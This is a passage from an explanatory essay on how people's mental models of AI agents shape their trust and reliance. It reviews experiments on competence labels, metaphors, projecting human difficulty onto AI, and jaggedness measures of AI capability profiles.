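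Participants planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by chatting with what they believed was a bot. The replies came from one of five customer-support workers, who searched a prepared database of hotels and flights and kept their replies emotionally neutral. Before chatting, some of the 140 people in the first study read that the bot was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", others read that it was modelled on a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant", and a control group got no label. The workers did not know which label each participant had seen. Other people had already rated these labels for competence and for warmth, meaning how friendly and sincere they sound. A second study with 120 people added labels of intermediate competence. Another 80 people only read a label and said whether they would try the system.

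These average ratings on five-point scales come from the first study, except for the last row, which comes from the 80 people who never used the agent.

| | Low-competence label | High-competence label |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it and help it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
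| Interest in trying it, from the label alone | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The competence results favour contrast theory. The agent was equally good for both groups, but people liked it better when they had expected less. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this partly to users forgiving fewer mistakes in a system they expect to be competent. Their figures suggest surprise more than disappointment, though, because even the high-competence group found the agent more usable than it had expected (3.58 against 3.10, a rise of 0.48 points). The rise for the low-competence group was 1.61 points.

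Warmth had a different effect, which gave assimilation theory some support. People who read a warm label were more willing to cooperate with the agent (4.23 against 3.85), wrote more and spent about four minutes longer with it. They were not significantly more willing to keep using it.

The second study is more relevant to the comparisons people really use, since nobody recommends treating an agent like a toddler. Willingness to go on using the agent was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler, 3.55 as a "young student", 3.45 as a "recent graduate" and 3.35 as a trained professional. With 20 people in each group, the small differences between the last three could easily be chance. There is good evidence that a very low label makes a capable agent look impressive, but almost none that "student" and "professional" lead to different opinions of it. The agent was also played by a human, so it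 performed far better than the toddler label suggested, and an agent that really made a toddler's mistakes would not have surprised people in the same way.

The final row of the table helps explain why companies prefer competent labels. A company needs people to try its product, and interest was almost twice as high for these labels. Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting users with a competent label and then lowering expectations as soon as the conversation starts, for example by having the agent mention that it is still learning. The official's colleague didn't need to attract a user, because the official was going to use the agent anyway.

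These results don't show that the low label made people better judges of the agent. Khadpe and colleagues measured opinions and intentions, and they found no significant difference in the kinds of words people used in the conversations. Participants told to expect a toddler ended up impressed, but the study didn't measure whether they were more likely to notice a wrong flight time.

### The comparisons people choose for themselves

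Most people form their picture of AI outside experiments. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited about 1,000 people a month for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, in samples that matched the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and education. They collected 11,790 metaphors after removing unusable answers, including some that seemed to be written by ChatGPT.

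A computer program grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the resulting 50 groups into 20 dominant metaphors, including the tool, the brain, the god and the thief. They also used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each answer made AI sound. Over the period, the human-likeness score rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%. These scores have no natural unit, so the direction of the change means more than its size. The rise suggests that people in the country were already coming to see AI as more human-like when comparisons to people, such as the intern and the graduate student, were appearing.

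The same people answered survey questions about whether they trusted AI and would use it. Together, the metaphors and the three scores explain 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use it. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

An r squared of 0.21 means only a modest improvement in prediction. If we guessed the average level of trust for every respondent and were typically off by one point, using the metaphors and their scores would reduce that error to about 0.89 points (the square root of 0.79). That is a respectable result for one short sentence about a large subject, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

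The link between metaphor and trust is also only a correlation. Someone who calls AI a thief may distrust it because of that metaphor, or may have chosen the word because she already distrusted it, perhaps after seeing a company train a model on her drawings. Among Cheng and colleagues' respondents, competent-sounding metaphors went with more trust and more willingness to use AI. But when Khadpe and colleagues randomly assigned competent labels in the travel experiment, people became less willing to keep using the agent. These results can both be true if people who have had good experiences with AI pick flattering metaphors for it, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss.

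Differences between groups also complicate the link between how people describe AI and how much they trust it. Across the whole sample, people who described AI in human terms tended to trust it more. Women were more likely than men to describe it this way, yet they may trust it less than men do. Respondents were also describing AI in general, and someone who thinks of AI as a thief may still rely on a particular agent to book trains.

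### Ratings and correct reliance

The official wants to know which comparison would help her accept the right rows and question the wrong ones. To find out, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong and record what each user does with them. Opinions and acceptance rates aren't enough. Suppose that 8 of the 50 rows are wrong and that two users each reject 10. One rejects all 8 bad rows and 2 good ones, while the other rejects 10 good rows and uses all 8 bad ones. Both accept 40 rows and might give the agent the same trust rating, but the first made better decisions about which rows to use.

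The April 2026 experiment on writing assistants by Rismani and colleagues comes closest to testing how the choice of comparison changes use, although it varied an explanation rather than a comparison. People whose video also explained how the assistant works did learn from it. For example, 79% of them knew that the system filters its suggestions before showing them, compared with 21% of the others. The researchers had planted an error in two of every five suggestions and logged every choice, so they could count how often people accepted faulty text.

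A person who chose suggestions without noticing errors would pick a faulty one about 40% of the time. The group that learned only how to use the assistant picked one 14.6% of the time, and the group that also learned how it works did so 22.6% of the time, so both were rejecting some faulty suggestions. The first group was roughly a quarter as likely to choose a faulty suggestion as a sound one, and the second a little over two-fifths as likely. In a 300-word letter, the length participants were aiming for, the first group would accept about 1.8 errors and the second about 3.3.

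The evidence that both groups filtered is stronger than the evidence that they differed. The gap between 14.6% and 22.6% could be due to chance (p = 0.084). The gap in accepted errors per word was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but it came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple tests. The group that learned only how to use the assistant also happened to have more native English speakers (67% against 42%), and when the researchers adjusted for this, the gap in errors per word fell just short of significance.

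Some participants also accepted a faulty suggestion and then corrected it, so acceptance doesn't quite measure reliance. The finished letters are a useful second measure, and the group that knew how the system works had more errors in those too. But these were spelling and grammar mistakes, which a careful reader can see on the page, whereas no reader can tell from a row in a table that the city has repealed the ordinance.

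Pochampally and colleagues' July 2026 study of students using the agent OpenClaw measured only attitudes. After each of the five tasks, the 20 students rated the agent's success, their trust in it and five other things, including how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The researchers did not compare these ratings with whether the agent had been right, or record whether students caught its mistakes. The study can therefore show that trust changes from task to task, but not whether students trusted the agent more when it was right.

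Students' trust in the agent was between 3.80 and 3.95 out of 5 for every task except the email to a professor, where it was lower. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the email being irreversible and visible to others, but the students also rated the agent's success lower on the email (3.70) than on the other tasks (4.30 to 4.80). Some of the drop in trust may therefore be a response to weaker work. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so this was the first time they had seen the agent do something with effects outside the computer.

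The students' comments reveal more about the mental models they started with. All of them had used ChatGPT, which in its simplest form only answers. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, 18 of the 20 considered OpenClaw riskier and 14 considered it more capable. All 20 objected that it had sent the email without asking them to confirm, and 18 said they wanted a preview. One student had told it to send the email once it was written and still thought it should have stopped for a review. OpenClaw did what the student asked, which is all a tool is expected to do, so the complaint makes more sense if the student was expecting an assistant. A new assistant writing to a professor on someone's behalf would probably show them the draft first.

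## How people predict one result from another

Whichever comparison the official uses, she has to judge the rows she hasn't checked from the ones she has. Two of the twelve she checked were wrong because the agent missed a repeal notice at the top of the page. If a student missed something that obvious twice, she would doubt the rest of the student's work, especially the harder parts, but the same inference can be badly wrong for an agent.

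### The ability model

Her reasoning follows the ability model, the assumption that success depends on one general ability set against the difficulty of the task. Test makers use a mathematical version called item response theory to place students and exam questions on a common scale. In its simplest form, the formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 95% when it is three units higher, and 5% when it is three units lower. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so a single number is enough to describe each student or question.

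A person's result on one question predicts their results on others fairly well, at least within one school subject. Schools teach the easy material first and build on it, so a pupil who can solve quadratic equations can almost always add fractions. Pupils also largely agree about which questions are hard. A teacher who has seen a few of a pupil's answers can therefore guess fairly well how the pupil did on the rest of the exam.

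Suppose a user thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while a weak agent passes 60% and 5%. (The formula gives roughly these figures for abilities of 3 and 0.3 and difficulties of 0 and 3.) The agent then fails an easy task. Strong agents fail 5% of easy tasks and weak ones fail 40%, so the chance that this agent is strong drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. The table gives the same calculation for each possible first result.

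| First result | Chance that the agent is strong | Predicted success on the next easy task | Predicted success on the next hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 78% | 28% |
| Passes an easy task | 61% | 81% | 33% |
| Fails an easy task | 11% | 64% | 10% |
| Passes a hard task | 91% | 92% | 46% |
| Fails a hard task | 34% | 72% | 21% |

Failing an easy task or passing a hard one changes the user's mind most because these results best distinguish weak agents from strong ones. A weak agent is eight times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy task, and a strong agent is ten times as likely as a weak one to pass a hard task. Failing a hard task is less informative because even a strong agent does so half the time.

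These predictions are correct if the agent really is one of the two types. But if it succeeds 66% of the time on both easy and hard tasks, the user underestimates it after seeing it fail one easy task, giving it a 10% chance on the next hard one. After seeing it succeed at one hard task, the user overestimates it, giving it a 92% chance on the next easy one.

More evidence can make this worse. Suppose one user gives this agent ten easy tasks, another gives it ten hard ones, and both see seven successes. The first user becomes almost certain that the agent is weak and expects it to pass 7% of hard tasks. The second becomes almost certain that it is strong and expects it to pass 95% of easy ones.

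These mistakes come from human projection, which is assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI system. The formula alone doesn't cause them, because a user who knew that the two kinds of task were equally hard for this agent could put that into the formula and get sensible predictions.

### School mathematics and ChatGPT

Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, then economists at Harvard, tested whether people project this way. In their model, a person's estimate of how hard a task is for an AI system is a weighted average of how hard it is for people and how hard it actually is for the system. The weight on human difficulty, λ, runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

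For their experiments in *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults, recruited online, who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed around a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

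In December 2023, 911 people predicted how ChatGPT had done on ten of these problems each, and another 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person had done. They tried each problem themselves first, and accurate predictions earned a bonus. The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, which is almost exactly right. But people trusted it too much on easy problems, expecting it to pass about 90% of the easiest, and too little on hard ones, expecting it to pass only about 65% of the hardest.

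The predictions for another person fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT, from about 85% to 30%. Dreyfuss and Raux offer evidence that people may have been picturing ChatGPT as a very good human test-taker, much as the official's colleague pictures the agent as a good student. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, predictions for other people fell almost as gently as those for ChatGPT (by 0.35 percentage points for each point of difficulty, against 0.32). The gentler fall for ChatGPT could also mean that people partly recognised that human difficulty is a poor guide to its performance.

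Participants next predicted ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had passed or failed a different problem, and then predicted again. As the ability model implies, success on a hard problem raised their estimate more than success on an easy one, by about 13 percentage points based on the fitted slope. Failure on an easy problem also lowered their estimate more than failure on a hard one, but the difference was only about 5 points.

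Raux told MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025) that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". These figures support the claim about successes more strongly than the one about mistakes. One reason may be that people also consider how similar two problems are. They were predicting the result on a hard problem, so they may have thought a failure on an easy one was less relevant.

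### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

Most users repeatedly decide which tasks to hand to an agent, and they see results only for the tasks they hand over. Dreyfuss and Raux show that, in this setting, projection pushes people towards using the agent for everything or for nothing.

Suppose the two users from the worked example could also give the tasks to people, who pass 78% of easy ones and 23% of hard ones. The agent still passes 66% of both kinds, so the best policy is to give people the easy tasks and the agent the hard ones. The user who has seen only hard tasks expects the agent to pass 50% of those and 95% of easy ones, so he gives it everything. It then fails a third of the easy tasks, but he takes each success on a hard task as such strong evidence of ability that he still believes the agent is strong. The user who has seen only easy tasks expects the agent to pass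 62% of those and 7% of hard ones, so she stops using it and gets no more results that could change her mind.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this for a person who projects fully and knows how well people do. Such a person can always go on using the AI for nothing, because they get no new evidence. They can go on using it for everything if its success rates on the two kinds of task are together high enough. But they never keep using it for only one kind, even when that is the best policy, because once they see the AI beat people on that kind, they conclude that it must beat them on the other. In an extension where the technology improves over time, people who project adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

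In a test of the theory, 117 people saw 60 mathematics problems. Half were grade-school problems with blue borders, and half were high-school problems with green borders. For each problem, participants chose either a random person or an AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. The success rates were the same as in the example above. At the end, participants decided who should do ten more problems of each colour.

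For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 read about a "black box", described without any reference to a person. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the plainer description to weaken projection. The share who chose the AI for both colours fell from 34% with Morgan to 15% with the black box, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55% to 73%.

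Even with Morgan, more than half the participants settled on partial adoption, which the theorem rules out under full projection. This suggests that many people project only partly, or stop projecting when the evidence is clear enough. The borders also showed participants which kind of task they were looking at, which is help that an agent's users rarely get.

Chance probably explains some of the over-adoption too. People beat the AI on easy problems by only 12 percentage points, which is hard to notice in a short series. A participant who split the 30 easy problems evenly between people and the AI would have more than a one in four chance of seeing the AI do at least as well. But chance should affect both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between 34% and 15%.

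The black box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI, which could reduce over-adoption without changing how they learn. When Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for participants' initial expectations, the gap stayed at about 20 percentage points. In an earlier run with 309 people, who weren't told the school level of each colour, the black box description also reduced over-adoption but didn't increase the share who made the best choice. So there is better evidence that a less human description stops people from using AI for everything than that it leads to good decisions.

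Over-adoption also meant few lost correct answers here. Over the final 20 problems, the best policy would get 14.4 right on average, compared with 13.2 for giving them all to the AI and only 10.1 for giving them all to people. Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to make over-adoption likely, so the experiment shows that projection can cause it but not how common it is at work.

### Strange errors from a parenting chatbot

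People also project onto AI their sense of which mistakes are understandable. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. Dewey condensed parenting books and articles into a set of questions and answers, which people then checked. It matches each new question to one in this set and shows its answer. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

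Suppose a parent asks Dewey which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey might explain whether to install the seat in the front or the back, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could imagine making the first mistake. The researchers selected five pairs of failures like this from real conversations. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but had rated one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding.

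In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents each read three useful exchanges followed by two useless ones. The failures were reasonable for half of them and strange for the other half. Strange failures reduced people's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did. Participants could then take a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. After reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% after strange ones. Only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and 6 (1.3%) in the second went on to use it within three weeks.

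When a person gives a bizarre answer, we reasonably worry about their other answers. Dewey's strange answers were weaker evidence, because it chooses answers by a measure of textual similarity that differs from a person's, and most of its answers are very useful. A strange error can even be safer than a reasonable-looking one, because the parent who gets baby food advice knows at once to ignore it. Raux suggested in the MIT IDE interview that developers could train AI to avoid the mistakes that most damage trust. That would make people more willing to use the system, but the remaining errors would be harder to notice.

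### Assuming that abilities move together

In the simplest version of the model, each agent has a single ability. A more flexible version gives each agent a separate ability for each subject, so someone can be good at geography and poor at art history. People judge each other's abilities by subject in this way, and Kelly and colleagues tested whether they also do so for AI.

In January 2023, 203 people in the United States answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy in each subject was close to that of the people. Two-thirds of the participants learned the true scores after each set.

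Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points more than themselves on average, and another person to score 0.8 points more. Feedback corrected much of this within the first four to six sets, and the estimates changed slowly after that. After all 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people who were just as accurate.

Kelly and colleagues then used item response theory to infer what participants believed about each subject. Assuming several separate abilities explained participants' estimates better than assuming a single one, for both AI and people, so participants did notice some strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real scores were about as closely related for AI as for people. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence"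 bias.

After the first round of feedback on the weaker AI systems, for example, participants saw that they had overestimated these systems overall and lowered their estimates by a similar amount in all four subjects. They did this even in video games and mathematics, where their first estimates had been too low. After four sets in each subject, their estimates were still too close to the system's overall average.

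The official would make the same mistake if the two repealed ordinances led her to distrust the fees as well. But people don't generalise without limit. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which people extended conclusions from mathematics to physics but not to literature.

### Predicting what an AI system will choose

Mathematics and trivia questions have right answers, but agents also make choices that depend on what the user wants. For example, the official's agent had to decide whether a city that limits rentals to 180 nights a year counts as "restricted". The official may assume that it made the choice she would have made.

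He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, measured this kind of assumption in a January 2025 experiment. They had 300 people make nine decisions involving small amounts of money. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a busy user facing the same decisions, and earned a bonus for coming close. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. These are the averages for four of the decisions.

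| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was at most a fifth of the way from what people chose to what GPT-4o chose.

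People also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. Participants who gave the stranger ten more tokens than others did expected it to give about 3.5 more. Generous participants expected more generosity from it even in a sharing problem they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. All participants were predicting the same system with the same instructions, so their own generosity didn't indicate what it would do.

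Experience with AI didn't seem to help, since participants who used it at least two days a week, or paid for it, were no more accurate than the others. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new people to predict other people's choices. These participants projected their own tastes to a similar extent, but their average predictions were much more accurate, because people's tastes are, on average, a good guide to what other people choose.

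The subject matter could explain why this result differs from the trivia experiment, where people relied less on their own scores to judge an AI system than to judge another person. Many people expect a machine to know more facts than they do, but when they predict which gambles it would choose, their own preferences are the only obvious starting point.

He and colleagues also show that a better AI system can lead to worse results for someone who projects. Suppose a user should delegate a decision only if the agent's choice will be within 10 tokens of her own, but she perceives only half the true gap. If the gap is 22 tokens, she thinks it is 11 and rightly decides for herself. If a new version reduces the gap to 18, she thinks it is 9, delegates, and ends up worse off than before.

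### Old models and present users

ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4o, used in these experiments, are far behind the models of late 2026, and the language models in the trivia study were even weaker. Whether this matters depends on the finding.

Findings about people are more likely to last than findings about a particular model. Participants in the mathematics study made their first predictions before they saw any of ChatGPT's results, so those predictions reflect how they thought about AI, regardless of what ChatGPT 3.5 could do. He and colleagues similarly expect people to keep projecting their own tastes, because people with different preferences who predict the same system will disagree in the direction of their own choices. But people may have changed since 2023, because many more of them now use AI regularly. The GPT-4o study found no benefit from experience, which is some evidence against this,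 although it compared different users at one time and didn't follow the same people as they learned.

The size and direction of people's prediction errors depend on the model. A system that can prove open conjectures would presumably get nearly all 414 school problems right, so people who projected would be about right on the easy ones and far too pessimistic on the hard ones. Future models may also make choices closer to what people expect. When He and colleagues tried three other models from the same period, people's predictions were still closer to human choices than to the models' choices in most cases, but they matched the two smaller models better than the larger ones.

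There still seems to be no direct replication of the mathematics or trivia experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent study, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used what they took to be one AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the system's answers to fix its accuracy on each task, so the results don't depend on any particular model.

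People carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If they rated the system's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because a system that does well at one language task may well be better than average at another. Still, the study confirms, with newer participants, that people treat a system's abilities as connected.

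It also found that people updated their beliefs within a task at about half the rate that Bayes's rule requires. In the worked example, a user who updated half as much after the agent failed an easy task would lower the predicted success rate on hard tasks from 28% to 19% instead of 10%. If the agent actually succeeds 66% of the time, smaller updates mean that a misleading failure distorts the prediction less, but the user also needs more evidence to reach the right figure.

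### When projection is a sensible default

Despite these errors, Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. A new user knows little about how an AI system works or what its developers trained it on, but a lot about what people find difficult, so starting from that knowledge could be entirely rational.

A user could instead ignore human difficulty and learn the agent's success rate separately for each kind of task, but this takes a lot of evidence. If the true rate is 66%, the user needs about 86 results to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, or about 860 results for ten such kinds of task. A user who assumes that the agent has a single ability learns much faster, because every result helps to predict every task, but what they learn may be wrong.

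Dreyfuss and Raux's model also gives a rule for how much to project. The user combines a guess based on human difficulty with direct evidence about the AI, and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. The weight on human difficulty is

λ = variance of the direct evidence / (variance of the direct evidence + variance of the guess)

where variance measures how far each tends to be from the truth. If a single piece of direct evidence has three times the variance of the guess, λ is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. Averaging nine independent pieces of evidence divides their variance by nine, and λ falls to 25%. On this view, projecting heavily is sensible at first and becomes a mistake if the user keeps doing it as results come in.

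The rule assumes that human difficulty is at least a rough guide to AI difficulty, but the evidence is mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied the logistic formula to thousands of language models, treating the models as the students. They compared the resulting difficulty of questions in six benchmarks with human measures such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems, but in some other sets longer answers went with slightly easier questions. The human measures are only proxies, since none is based on how many people got a question right.

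Their study also gives some support to the ability model. They tested newer language models that weren't used to calculate the difficulties, and these also did worse on the questions that the formula rated as harder. Difficulty is evidently somewhat consistent across language models, even if it differs from what people find hard. Someone with access to these difficulty ratings could use the formula without projecting their own sense of difficulty onto the model.

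In competition mathematics, human difficulty ratings are a more useful guide. *RIDE* (2025) reports that 35 language models tended to do worse on problems that people rated as harder, with a correlation of about −0.5 between the ratings and the models' average accuracy. Someone who knew only which of two problems people find harder, and guessed that models would do worse on that one, would be right roughly 62% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The exact figure depends on which of the study's measures of AI difficulty is used.

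In other subjects, the link between what people find hard and what AI finds hard varies more. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that, in one set of reading items, models did better on the questions that more people got right, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.56. For some fourth-grade history questions, the correlation was negative. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that when AI systems grade children's short written answers, the questions on which human graders disagree are not reliably the ones that the AI grades badly.

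AI systems are not yet good at translating between the two scales. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that language models are poor at estimating how hard students will find a question, partly because they can't set aside their own knowledge. Larger models' estimates agreed more with one another but not necessarily with the students' results.

The official should rely on projection more in some parts of the report than in others. She has direct evidence about repealed ordinances, and she should use it even though a student would find the notices easy to spot. She has checked nothing in the section on enforcement, so her best guess there is still that the agent will struggle where a student would. She could replace that guess with evidence by spending an afternoon looking up enforcement records.

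## How AI capability profiles differ from a person's

The official's sense of what a student would find hard is a good guide to the report only if the agent finds the same things hard. In September 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who ran an experiment with consultants, described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks AI does easily and seemingly similar ones it can't do. Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, citing a model that couldn't tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, thinks the paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues probably inspired him.

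### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure jaggedness in January 2026. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start with a list of tasks that both people and the model have attempted. Raw scores on different tasks aren't comparable, because 75% may be excellent on one test and poor on another. They therefore convert each score into a z-score, which is the model's distance from the human average in human standard deviations:

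z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A model with a z-score of 0 does as well as the average person. At +2 it does better than about 98% of people, if human scores follow a normal curve.

The second step is to clip the extremes. On some tasks a computer is so far ahead of people that one score would swamp all the others, so anything above +3 counts as +3, and anything below −3 counts as −3. (A score of +3 is close to the 99.9th percentile of people.) The jaggedness index, J, is then the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

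J = √(average of (z − average z)²)

The index is 0 for a model that differs from people by the same amount and in the same direction on every task. A model that scores +2 on everything and one that scores −2 on everything both get 0, so a user also needs to know the model's overall level.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two of Google's models and two tests, AIME and ARC-AGI-1. AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high-school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

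| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, so z = +1.99 | 14.25, so z = +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, so z = −1.02 | 75%, so z = +0.47 |
| Average z-score | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics.

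This doesn't show that AI models are becoming less jagged, and Morris and colleagues present the two tests only as an illustration. One problem is that AIME scores can't exceed +2.50 standard deviations, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most half a standard deviation in mathematics, compared with more than two and a half on the puzzles. Almost any general improvement would therefore have lowered the index.

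Adding a third task could also reverse the trend. If both models scored −2 on it, the index would rise from 1.70 to 1.76. The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. The AIME average comes from students unusually good at mathematics. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the +3 limit, and their indices would be 2.01 and 1.26.

A serious measurement therefore needs a longer list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues discuss several ways to make one. A list of human cognitive abilities would have only ten to twenty entries. A list of practical skills would help the official more in deciding what to delegate, but one existing catalogue has about 14,000 skills.

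An index based on broad skills also misses unevenness among similar tasks, such as the fifty rows of the official's table. *GENSTRAT* (2026) measures this unevenness in language models that play strategy games. It describes each game by five numbers and fits a smooth surface that uses them to predict how well a model plays. "Local jaggedness" is the variation left over from this fit after subtracting measurement noise. To test how stable the measure is, the researchers split each game's data at random and ranked nine models on each half. The same two models were the most jagged in both halves, but the full rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.57.

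### Why it matters that people are uneven too

People's abilities are uneven too. Many excellent mathematicians, for example, are poor at visual puzzles. If people's scores on the two tests were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, about one person in eight would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro by the index, and about one in ninety would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Morris and colleagues answer that they compare a model with a large group of people, not an individual. They call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the same pattern as the group's. This explains how the index works, but not why a user should worry more about an uneven agent than about an uneven colleague.

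People's abilities are uneven too, but in familiar ways. A job title or a short conversation tells us a lot about what someone can do, and some combinations of strengths and weaknesses hardly ever occur. An official wouldn't be surprised if a planning student knew nothing about tax law. But if the student had correctly copied the fees from fifty ordinances, she would be very surprised to find that he had overlooked a notice at the top of the page, so she wouldn't think to check for that mistake.

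Someone who has used the same agent on similar work for a year may know its weak spots better than those of a colleague who started last week. The agent's abilities are still as uneven as before, but the unevenness does less harm because the user knows where to look for mistakes.

### Predicting success from a profile

The official can't use the jaggedness index to decide which rows to check. She would need to compare what each row requires with what the agent can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this that places tasks and models on the same scales.

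Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Each scale has a rubric that describes its levels, from 0 to 5 and above, with examples. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

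The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level the questions demanded. At each level, they left out questions that demanded a higher level of anything else, so that a lack of chemistry knowledge, for example, wouldn't look like poor reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The curves are S-shaped, as in the ability model, but each language model has 18 abilities instead of one.

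One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that typically require levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. On the olympiad problems in OlymMATH, it scored 13.3% on the harder set, which requires levels of about 4 to 5, and 61.8% on the easier set. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that require less reasoning than the easier olympiad problems but also require scientific knowledge. All four tests are supposed to measure reasoning, so someone who saw only one score could conclude that the model reasons well or that it barely reasons at all.

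The final version of the study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, also tests whether the ratings can predict success on individual questions. For each language model, the researchers trained a simple statistical program on some of the model's results and used it to predict the rest. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success was given a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Predicting from a model's average score alone gives every question the same chance of success, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

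| What the program had to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks it hadn't seen | 0.81 |
| Questions from benchmarks it hadn't seen | 0.75 |

The predicted chances of success were also close to the actual rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports roughly 88% accuracy on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUROC doesn't measure the share of predictions that were right.

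The official's report is unlike any benchmark, so 0.75 is probably the most relevant figure for her. Given one correct row and one wrong row, a predictor with that score would rate the correct one as safer three times out of four. That would help her choose which rows to check first, but she still couldn't skip checking.

She also can't use the published profiles, because the strongest model in the study is o1, from 2024. Very few questions in the set are hard enough to challenge today's models, and the set tests little of what agents do. It also contains no images, which is a serious gap given how current models fail.

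### Whether easy tasks are safe

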